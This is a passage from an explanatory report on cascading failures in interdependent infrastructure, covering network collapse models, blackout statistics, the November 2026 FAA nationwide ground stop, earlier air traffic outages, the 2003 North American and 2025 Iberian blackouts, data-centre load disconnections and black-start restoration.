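The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues show how one of these collapses unfolds round by round. If 38 per cent of nodes fail at the start, the core shrinks and then settles at about 37 per cent of the original nodes. If 40 per cent fail, the core shrinks to 53 per cent in the first round, then to 43, 39 and 36. The losses slow until a round removes only about 1.5 per cent of the original nodes, but then they grow again, and by the fifteenth round nothing is left. Someone watching might mistake the slowdown for the end of the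 collapse.

When two networks depend on each other, each loss in one cuts off a few more nodes in the other and leaves the surviving nodes with fewer links, so the next loss cuts off more. If the initial damage is below a threshold, the cascade stops before the survivors become too poorly connected. Above that threshold, they become so weakly linked that the losses start growing, and there is no smaller core at which the cascade could stop.

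"Sudden" therefore means that a little extra damage makes an enormous difference, not that the collapse is quick. Just beyond the threshold, the number of rounds is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the distance from it, so a system a hundred times closer takes about ten times as many rounds to collapse. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, but if each took several minutes, operators would have some time to intervene.

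Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs, which helps a single network survive random failures, can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. In a single network, most random failures hit minor nodes and leave the hubs working. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one can fail because it relies on a minor node in the other. For example, a major telephone exchange can fail if its only power comes through one small substation and that substation goes down.

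Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later showed that the collapse becomes gradual again if the networks are coupled loosely enough. Engineers can loosen the coupling with measures as simple as batteries at the exchange, which keep it working while crews repair the grid.

### When the load moves elsewhere

Nodes in that model fail because they lose a connection, but power lines often fail because they overload. When one line fails, its load shifts to the others. Suppose five identical lines can carry 100 units each and share the load equally. If each carries 75 units and one fails, the other four carry about 94 each and keep working. If each carries 85, the lines have less spare capacity, so the same fault puts about 106 on each of the other four and they all overload.

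Dobson, an electrical engineer, and Carreras, a physicist, describe cascading failure as the usual mechanism of large blackouts, including the one that hit an area of 50 million people in north-eastern America in August 2003. They worked with several colleagues on how such cascades affect the overall pattern of blackouts. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2004), they studied the statistics of many blackouts rather than the details of particular ones.

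In North American records, very large blackouts were more common than one might expect from the number of small ones. *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) described the sizes of these blackouts as having a power-law tail. Suppose that one blackout in 10 exceeds 100 megawatts. In a thin-tailed pattern where every further 100 megawatts makes a blackout ten times rarer, only one in 10 billion would exceed 1,000 megawatts. In a simple power-law pattern, where a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, one in 100 would. A planner who assumed the thin-tailed pattern would hardly bother to prepare for a blackout of more than 1,000 megawatts.

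Researchers suspected that power grids run close to a critical point, a load at which the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger. *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (Carreras and Newman, 2002) uses three models to investigate this point. In their transmission model, Carreras and colleagues found that operating near such points can produce a distribution of blackout sizes with a tail like that of real blackouts.

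A grid can drift close to its limits without anyone choosing to run it there. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) adds slow changes to a model of a grid: demand grows, engineers respond to failures, and companies add generating capacity. Growth uses up the grid's spare capacity, and the responses to blackouts restore some of it. In *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids*, the journalist Fairley (2013) compares this to a growing pile of sand that crumbles whenever it gets too steep. He also says that pressure to cut costs can lead operators to accept higher and higher loads.

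This is plausible, but a heavy tail is weak evidence for it, because other processes can produce the same tail.

### Robust yet fragile

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described one way a small fault can spread into a large failure, which they called highly optimised tolerance. They imagined a forester who wants as much timber as possible but must leave some land empty as firebreaks. The forester puts most firebreaks where sparks usually land and leaves large unbroken stands elsewhere. Most fires are then small, but a few are enormous. The forest yields more timber than a randomly planted one, but it does badly if sparks start landing somewhere new.

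Carlson and Doyle described such systems as "robust, yet fragile". In their account, the heavy tail comes from designing well for particular hazards and doesn't require a critical point. If a grid has instead drifted to a critical point, more spare capacity should help against most kinds of fault, at least until demand catches up. If its designers have optimised it for familiar faults, someone also has to look for the unfamiliar ones, and an attacker may look for them too. Real grids could easily have both problems.

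Manheim accepts that computer networks are not generally fragile, but he attributes this to engineers deliberately designing them to withstand expected faults. The engineers also limit that protection, for instance by keeping as few backups as their reliability target allows, so it may not cover unexpected faults.

Both outages fit this description well. CrowdStrike's fast updates protected customers against new attacks, but the speed let a faulty file reach millions of computers in little over an hour. AWS's three enactors protected its directory against the loss of any one of them, but they did not protect it when one ran late. Neither company should have left out its protection, because new attacks and broken machines are common, and customers would probably have had many more small failures without it.

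### Where the models go wrong

The series formula and the paired networks leave out the people who run the system. AWS's engineers limited the queue, restarted machines and overrode the health checks, and a model without them would have predicted a longer outage. The power-grid researchers did include engineers, but mainly as people who upgrade the grid over the years. Operators can also make a cascade worse, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut the flow of cooling water, so leaving people out can bias the results in either direction.

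The models also tend to treat parts as either working or failed. In the paired networks, a group of nodes cut off from the core stops working at once. In reality, a town cut off from the grid may still have a small power station, a hospital may have a generator, and not every power station needs a constant telephone connection. The 39 per cent threshold is therefore not an estimate for any country's infrastructure, but the models are useful for showing that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into an abrupt one.

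A map of links is a particularly poor guide to how failures spread through a power grid. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance and related properties, so the loss of one line can overload another far away while the lines next to it stay within their limits. Many network models instead have damage spread from a node to its neighbours. The map also doesn't show spare capacity. A substation with many connections may have plenty, while a line between two minor substations may be near its limit on a hot afternoon. To find that line, an engineer has to know how much power is flowing and how much each line can carry, and has to repeat the calculation when the flows change.

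## What happens when air traffic control fails?

American air traffic control divides its work among three kinds of facility. Controllers in airport towers handle aircraft on and around the runways. Approach facilities guide aircraft between the airport and cruising altitude, and 22 en route centres handle aircraft at high altitude. A national command centre coordinates the traffic and can order a ground stop, which holds aircraft at their departure airports.

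Each en route centre covers tens of thousands of square miles, so its controllers talk to pilots through distant radio transmitters and track them with distant radars. One telecommunications network carries the voices and the radar data. The contractor L3Harris operates this network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. L3Harris says the network links more than 4,400 FAA facilities, according to Hindustan Times. Perrow viewed air traffic control fairly favourably because controllers have time to correct a mistake, but a fault in the network can reach centres across the country in minutes.

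### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In 2026, L3Harris was replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October, one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new device at an FAA radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on Friday 13 November, and at 3.36 pm Eastern Time radar and radio became unstable at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reports that staff at the Indianapolis centre noticed first, when they had trouble reaching flight crews. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the instability affected 17 of the 22 centres and at times disrupted both the main and the backup lines.

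The FAA stopped all departures at 3.54 pm and allowed them again at 8.15 pm, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the trouble began, and all of them landed safely. The halt was the longest nationwide ground stop since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern network would easily handle that, but this one relied on routers (the devices that direct data through a network) built in 2001. Finding the source took hours. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had installed a similar device three weeks earlier.

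Figures for the number of flights affected differ widely, mostly because sources counted different things. The analytics firm Cirium calculated that about 11,000 flights, with more than 1.5 million passengers, had been due to leave American airports after 4 pm. By 8 pm the tracking site FlightAware had counted 5,000 cancellations and more than 10,000 delays, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). Another tracking site, Flightradar24, put cancellations at nearly 10,000 by 11.30 pm. According to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), the FAA lists 12,462 cancellations on its question-and-answer page but cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

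The highest figure, more than 18,000, comes from Reuters. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) gives it as the number of flights cancelled, but The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* gives it as the number disrupted over three days, which fits the other counts better.

### How the explanation changed

On the first evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, blamed an "incredibly old" network whose equipment had received more data than it could handle. He said none of the newly installed equipment had gone down. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the FAA had been patching the system's software and the new technology was overwhelming the old. Unnamed sources told CBS News that an update had made the network reboot and then crash (*FAA ground stop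 halts flights at DFW and Dallas Love Field airports*). Officials later described a flood of messages rather than a crash.

According to JC Post's *What is known so far about why flights were grounded nationwide* (2026), Duffy said by Saturday that a contractor had been replacing copper with fibre at a remote site, and that the router there had started to overload the system. The equipment that failed under the load included old Cisco routers that the FAA said should have been replaced in 2006. The device that overloaded it was new and came from Juniper Networks, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

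HPE disputed the blame. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that the device was a converter, not a router. It turns signals from old telephone-style circuits into the data packets that modern networks carry. Neri said it had worked as L3Harris configured it, but with an unnecessary feature switched on: multicasting, which sends the same message to many recipients at once.

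L3Harris gave its own explanation on 30 November, saying it had found "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit. It had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change. HPE told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that it was not the company L3Harris had asked. That seems to point to Cisco, but according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Cisco report on the failure concluded that the two products can work together if integrated properly.

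On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee a more detailed account, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. The main fibre line at El Dorado had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and this prevented the new device from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The flood spread through the network until it reached the en route centres.

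Duffy put it differently to a Senate subcommittee the next day, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. He said that the device itself was sound but that L3Harris had configured it in a way that sent data in a loop, which he called "our vendor's error".

Despite the quarrel, these explanations are fairly compatible. They describe a faulty fibre line, a forced installation, an unnecessary feature and old routers with little spare capacity, and probably none of these would have caused the failure alone. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the flooding feature on more than 60 other Juniper devices. It had presumably been on at those sites too without causing trouble, so it can't be the whole explanation. The faulty line might explain why El Dorado was different, but not why the device in Amarillo also began flooding the network when the one in El Dorado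 came on.

If the accounts are right, the ground stop closely resembles one of Perrow's system accidents, though as Duffy describes it, it sounds more like ordinary bad workmanship. It also shows how hard it is to diagnose a fault that falls between specialities. On a conference call before Thanksgiving, L3Harris, Cisco and HPE seemed to blame one another, according to people familiar with the call. HPE's claim that its device worked exactly as configured could be true without explaining the failure.

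Everyone involved also had a reason to prefer a particular answer. Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment, L3Harris had a large contract to protect, and HPE's shares had fallen 4.5 per cent in a day.

The hearings left several points unsettled. Bedford's account was preliminary. The FAA had not independently confirmed the incompatibility when L3Harris announced it, and L3Harris did not say why the flood had spread so far. Duffy complained that the company had not handed over its network logs, but L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them since 14 November. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy asked his department's inspector general on 2 December to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. Mullin said on the first day that there was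 also no evidence of a rogue AI system, and the company behind a new AI tool for managing air traffic denied any connection.

A senator asked Duffy why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon. He replied that his department had thought of El Dorado as "a very remote location" that would have little or no effect on national airspace. The officials should have judged the site by how much traffic it could send, but they judged it by the traffic it served.

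### Two failures in 2023

The previous nationwide ground stop, on 11 January 2023, happened because pilots could not complete a required safety check. The FAA sends pilots notices about hazards on their route, and pilots have to check them before take-off, as THV11's *Clinton National Airport still seeing delays after nationwide ground stop* explains. The FAA found that contract staff had accidentally deleted files while trying to resynchronise the main database for these notices with its backup. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to them by radio. The stop lasted less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026), although delays continued for the rest of the day.

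Britain's air traffic control failure on 28 August 2023 began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS, the company that controls British en route traffic, uses a program to work out which part of each planned flight crosses British airspace. This flight's route included two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. While looking for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, the program picked the wrong DVL and produced a route that made no sense.

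NATS's engineers had designed the program to stop in such a case, so that it would never pass wrong data to controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. None of the more than 15 million flight plans the program had handled since 2018 had contained this combination.

British controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of stored flight plans. Staff entered further plans by hand, but much too slowly for a public holiday in August, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review published in 2024 by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator. More than four hours passed before NATS called in the program's manufacturer, which had the knowledge that NATS needed for the repair.

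Backups helped little in either Britain or Arkansas. The British case was a common-cause failure, meaning that the same problem disabled both the main system and its backup. In El Dorado, Arkansas, the backup line was copper, unlike the main line, but it connected to the same network and let the flood of data in. A spare line or computer protects against the loss of the original, but it may do nothing against bad data, which can pass through the spare just as easily.

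### Why the aircraft landed safely

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can stop and stay stopped without causing harm. An aircraft parked on the ground is in one. A nuclear reactor's safe state is much harder to maintain, because operators have to keep cooling the reactor after they shut it down.

An aircraft at 35,000 feet does not reach its safe state until it lands, which can take hours. On 13 November, controllers had to guide thousands of aircraft to a landing with radar and radio that worked only intermittently. By 7.05 pm, 670 flights had returned to their departure airports and another 157 had diverted. The ground stop helped by keeping more aircraft from taking off.

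Controllers and pilots had several fallbacks during this period. The FAA has backup radios, which it introduced after a damaged telephone cable silenced 22 of one centre's channels for four hours in 1967. An en route centre's computers combine data from up to 64 radars with the satellite-derived positions that aircraft broadcast. If radar becomes unreliable, controllers can assign aircraft different altitudes or space them by time, using pilots' own position reports. A pilot flying on instruments who loses contact follows the last approved route at altitudes set by the rules, so controllers can predict where the aircraft will go. Airliners also carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, independently of anyone on the ground. In the days after the ground stop, officials did not say which of their procedures controllers had used.

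Most of these fallbacks are old and simple, and they don't all rely on the same network. They can handle the aircraft already in the air, but not a normal day's traffic, so they work best alongside a ground stop.

Stopping departures only helps if somebody is willing to do it. After the 2023 stop, the computer scientist Philip Huff told THV11 that the worst case would have been to keep flying with the safety systems off. In 2026 the FAA stopped departures 18 minutes after the trouble began, before anyone knew the cause. Bedford told Congress that Duffy had told them to do whatever was needed if they were not completely sure it was safe, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The decision was expensive and left some travellers stranded for days, but the loss was mostly time and money.

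### Replacing a network that is in use

Much of the FAA's equipment is too old. After the January 2023 outage, the agency reviewed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the FAA had rated 51 of them unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, or 76 per cent in total. Some facilities still use floppy disks, and workers sometimes have to 3D-print spare parts for obsolete machines, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

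The old network also fails when no one is upgrading it. On 21 September 2026, both data links to the approach facility in Philadelphia failed, one because a construction crew accidentally cut it. The FAA halted flights into New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Washington for eight hours, and about 9,500 flights were delayed or cancelled. Duffy's argument that doing nothing would add even more risk was therefore reasonable.

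But modernisation can also be a hazard. The work at El Dorado was an upgrade, and the 2023 deletion happened during work on a live database. Hanson mentions a closer precedent from 2009, when a technician for Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. During an upgrade, old and new equipment have to work together in combinations that perhaps neither manufacturer has tested.

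The FAA said it had tested the device for a year and that 68 installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. That record does not rule out a serious risk. Even if one installation in 50 were going to cause a flood, there would be about a 25 per cent chance that none of the first 68 would. The full programme involves more than 3,600 devices. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a nationwide failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 30 per cent.

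A staged release, the precaution that CrowdStrike lacked, might not have helped either. A flaw that appears only when a device is used with a damaged line and a copper backup may stay hidden until the 69th site. Limiting how many messages any one site can send would be more useful, because a bad installation would then harm only its own part of the network. Bedford said the episode had exposed a design flaw that the FAA had already taken steps to address.

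Closer supervision would help too, but the FAA may not have the people for it. Duffy admitted to senators that oversight of L3Harris had been inadequate and said it was "hard to get people with those skill sets", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The agency can't easily dismiss the company, because L3Harris owns the network. Duffy has proposed a new one run by AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, but warned that changing contractors could introduce more risk.

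Congress approved $12.5 billion for the overhaul in July 2025, and by December 2026 the FAA had committed about $4.5 billion of it. The FAA had replaced around 70 per cent of the copper lines with fibre, but Bedford warned that the new lines would not prevent outages without a modern network. He told the House subcommittee that this network and a new common software platform for controllers were both behind schedule. The agency aims to finish the first phase by December 2028.

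The GAO doubts that the planning is good enough. In September 2026 it reported that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate and no single master schedule. As of May, the agency was running 11,389 separate, uncoordinated project schedules. NextGen, an earlier modernisation programme, began in 2003, and Representative Troy Nehls claimed at the House hearing that the FAA had deployed less than 20 per cent of it (Skinner, 2026, *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*).

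After the ground stop, the FAA paused further installations of Juniper devices. Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) reported that the agency was meanwhile relying on the 25-year-old Cisco routers that the upgrade was supposed to replace.

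## How does a power grid collapse, and how is it restarted?

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at the moment they use it. Grid operators therefore cannot stop and wait, as the FAA could by holding aircraft on the ground when radar and radio became unreliable on 13 November 2026. A bad enough imbalance between supply and demand can black out a whole country in a couple of minutes. The machinery usually survives, but most power stations need electricity from outside before they can start again.

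### What operators have to hold steady

Grids use alternating current, which goes through 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The large turbines on a grid spin in step with one another, and the frequency depends on their speed. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning turbines, which slow down. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up.

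Suppose a European grid is supplying 30,000 MW, and its spinning machines hold enough energy to carry that load for four seconds, or 120,000 megawatt-seconds. A station producing 1,500 MW fails. The machines now lose 1.25 per cent of their energy every second. Energy depends on the square of speed, so they slow by about half that percentage, and the frequency falls by roughly 0.3 hertz in the first second. To stop the fall, automatic controls raise the output of other stations within seconds. If that isn't enough, relays in continental Europe start cutting off blocks of customers at 49 hertz to save the rest.

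Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives the current, and it varies from place to place. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment during each cycle without doing useful work. Motors and heavily loaded lines lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, while capacitors and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by supplying it. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators need equipment that can supply or absorb it in the region where the voltage needs correcting.

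Operators also follow a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N lines, transformers and generators in service to keep working after losing any one of them. In the earlier example of five lines that can carry 100 units each, a load of 75 on each line meets the rule and a load of 85 does not. After a loss, operators have to adjust the grid, typically within half an hour, so that it can survive another. The rule protects well against separate faults, but much less well if one cause removes several elements together or if the next loss comes before operators have adjusted to the last.

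Relays protect individual pieces of equipment. They measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker when the readings look dangerous, because a short circuit can wreck a transformer and running at the wrong speed can break a turbine's blades. But disconnecting a line pushes its load onto other lines, and disconnecting a generator removes power and voltage control that the grid may badly need, so the grid can collapse even when every relay works as intended.

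### North America, 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the lines. The most detailed account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 1.31 pm, an approximately 600 MW generator at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shut down while operators were pushing it to supply more reactive power. The area was then short of voltage support, but it still met the N-1 rule. Investigators later calculated that at 3.05 pm the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses.

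By then, FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms without knowing it. The program that alerted them to tripped lines and bad voltages had stalled at 2.14 pm, but their screens showed no warning of this. The computer that ran it failed at 2.41. A backup computer took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed thirteen minutes later. Technicians restarted the machines shortly after three but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. The loss of both computers was a common-cause failure, much like the one that stopped both British flight-plan computers twenty years later.

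Between 3.05 and 3.42 pm, three 345,000-volt lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Power lines sag when they heat up, but none of these was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Neighbouring companies telephoned about strange readings, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarms and did not see a problem. None of them told the technicians that the computers were in trouble until about 3.42. The regional coordinator also had an incomplete view of the grid, because one of its engineers had switched off an automatic program that estimated the grid's state, to correct bad data, and had forgotten to switch it back on.

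As the large lines dropped out, smaller ones overloaded and failed. At 4:05:57, a relay on the Sammis-Star line, the last large route into northern Ohio from the east, measured a high current and a low voltage. A short circuit produces the same readings, so the relay opened the line, although there was no short circuit. Power surged along the remaining routes through Michigan and Ontario, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generators had shut down. The Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the loss at 61,800 MW in an area with some 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

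The investigators estimated that cutting off 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line opened would have prevented the cascade. This was about 2.4 per cent of the load the region later lost. The operators had an hour to do it after a power line first touched a tree, but no one in the control room knew it was necessary.

According to an abstract of its findings, the Task Force put ["inadequate system understanding"] first among its groups of causes, ahead of poor awareness on the day, untrimmed trees and weak support from the coordinators. FirstEnergy had not studied how little voltage support Cleveland had. Very little of this was beyond human understanding, since engineers could have done the study and anyone could have seen that the trees needed trimming. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported the recommendation that a single body write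 and enforce reliability rules. That body became NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards had until then been voluntary.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian collapse was far quicker, and voltage rose instead of falling. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected.

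For about half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. Both steps lightened the load on the lines, which then supplied more reactive power and raised the voltage.

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid had met the N-1 rule all morning when the first generators tripped at 12.32 pm. Solar plants producing over 700 MW disconnected in a single event in the province of Badajoz, and plants producing nearly 1,000 MW more disconnected in five provinces within two seconds. The voltage on the 400,000-volt network climbed above 435,000 volts. The link to Morocco disconnected, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the links to France disconnected too. At 12.33 and 29 seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all power.

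Too much voltage can break down insulation and destroy equipment, so generators disconnect when it gets too high. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants that remained. Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing some reactive power, which then went unabsorbed, and the lines that had carried their output were now lightly loaded and supplied even more of it. The grid's last defence is to cut off customers when the frequency falls. This could not fix the voltage problem and may well have worsened it, because serving fewer customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded.

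Many of the controls had worked as the rules required. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants keep a fixed ratio between reactive power and useful power regardless of voltage, so a plant could comply fully and still do nothing to counter a voltage rise. If it cut its output, perhaps because the price of electricity had fallen, it also absorbed less reactive power. Spain also let its network run at up to 435,000 volts in normal operation, compared with 420,000 in most of continental Europe. This left a narrow margin before generators could disconnect. However, Power Peak Digest noted that the panel could not explain some of the disconnections in its earlier factual report.

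Testing the grid against each possible single loss (the N-1 criterion) did not help much because no single loss caused the collapse. An operator running these tests would have had to assume that the remaining plants would stay connected, which depended on hundreds of voltage settings that no one had in one place.

Some people blamed the blackout on Spain's reliance on renewable energy. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) also reported that the panel considered the inability to control overvoltage a key factor. I think the distinction is fair but easy to overstate. Wind and solar plants were prominent among the generators that shut down, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes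 of Iberian blackout*. Their electronics can usually adjust reactive power very quickly, but the rules had not required this. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain changed the relevant procedure on 12 June 2025, less than seven weeks after the blackout, so that renewable plants could help control voltage.

### When the customers disconnect first

Grid engineers have traditionally worried about power stations suddenly disconnecting, and they now also worry about customers doing the same. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and it can switch to its own batteries and generators almost instantly if the grid voltage seems abnormal.

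At 7.56 am on 22 July 2026, a wire on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. The line is part of the largest American grid, which PJM Interconnection runs for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. The apparent cause was overheating due to badly tightened bolts, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which includes preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. Circuit breakers isolated the fault in two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second. They then reconnected the line several times, which is normal because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault had not cleared, so each attempt caused another disturbance.

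Within half a minute, data centres using 2,970 MW had left the grid. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW to leave about a minute later. These two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion gives a total of 3,869 MW and PJM about 3,800 MW. NERC's review of a similar event in July 2024 had found that some data centres had controls that counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three in a minute. The repeated reconnections in 2026 could have set off the same controls, though Dominion has not confirmed this.

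The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, a small deviation. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes allowed, and operators lowered the voltage by switching equipment in and out. The data centres were back on the grid within half an hour. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, quoted the head of a sensor company whose customers had noticed flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators.

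The grid coped well, but the engineers were worried that such a minor fault had caused the disturbance. "This was a normally cleared fault," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, and he thought the data centres were disconnecting too early. Under the N-1 rule, operators plan for the loss of a line, but here the loss of a line also removed as much demand as several power stations supply. The data centres behaved like duplicates with a high beta, meaning that they tended to fail together, because many had similar settings and were exposed to the same voltage dip.

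The events are also getting larger. PJM says two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each, although Utility Dive reports that NERC put the loss in a February 2025 event at 1,800 MW. Dominion lists maximum loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW for its two main clusters of data centres. The clusters may not peak at the same time, but a similar fault could evidently remove much more than 3,800 MW.

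NERC's board noted in its *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) that data centres and similar users had disconnected unexpectedly many times since 2022, and that planning studies had not predicted the losses. On 4 May 2026, before the Virginia event, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with such customers. The alert set out seven actions, including collecting the settings at which each data centre disconnects, simulating the loss of many at once, and installing recorders and direct lines of communication. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described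 the problem as urgent because the disconnections happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

NERC's annual reliability report in June was less alarming. According to the American Public Power Association's summary (2026), the North American grid performed reliably in 2025, but two losses of data-centre load exceeded 1,000 MW, and breakdowns kept 9.2 per cent of conventional generation out of service, up from the usual 7 or 8 per cent.

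The obvious remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wind and solar plants also used to disconnect too early, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. PJM (2026) proposed ride-through requirements for existing and new data centres on 8 September. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had already ordered NERC to file its first enforceable standards for such customers by 31 December 2026, but these will cover matters such as connection requirements and modelling data. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. In November, grid operators sent FERC wider plans for connecting large users. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new users and new power stations together in a one-year review.

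Ride-through rules should help a lot, since data centres' own equipment determines when they disconnect from the grid. The rules would also expose owners' computers to a little more risk to protect the grid, so owners and grid operators will probably argue about where to set the limits.

### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers call the restart of a dead grid a black start. They cannot simply close all the switches, because a large coal or gas station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. If a few small generators did start, the demand of a whole country would immediately overload them and shut them down.

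Restarting the grid therefore begins with stations that can start without power from it. Hydroelectric plants are the best suited, because water turns the turbine as soon as the gates open, and a battery or small diesel generator can run the controls. Some gas turbines can also start with a diesel engine or a battery. Nuclear plants are little use at this stage because they need reliable outside power for normal operation, and after a blackout their emergency generators are needed to power the reactor's cooling systems.

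Operators use the first station to energise a line to a larger station, which can then start its own pumps. They have to watch the voltage closely, because a long line with almost no load raises it, as happened in Spain. They also connect customers in small blocks to give the generators a load. By the earlier arithmetic, if a 300 MW island (a part of the grid running on its own) also holds four seconds' worth of energy, adding a block of only 15 MW lowers its frequency by about 0.3 hertz in the first second. Each block may also draw much more than it did before the blackout, since refrigerators and heating or cooling systems all start together.

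Several islands usually grow at once, and operators then join them. Before operators close the switch between two islands, the voltages and frequencies have to be nearly equal and the peaks of the two alternating currents have to line up. Otherwise, a large surge can damage generators or make the relays disconnect everything again.

Spain had help from its neighbours: a line from France was live again twelve minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco about twenty minutes later. Operators could therefore extend power inwards from both ends while hydroelectric plants started islands in between. Portugal depended on two of its own stations for the first hours, and neither got an island running until the late afternoon. Power Peak Digest mentions failed black-start attempts and lines that tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 12.22 am, some 12 hours after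 the blackout, and Spain's at about 4 am, some 15 and a half hours after it.

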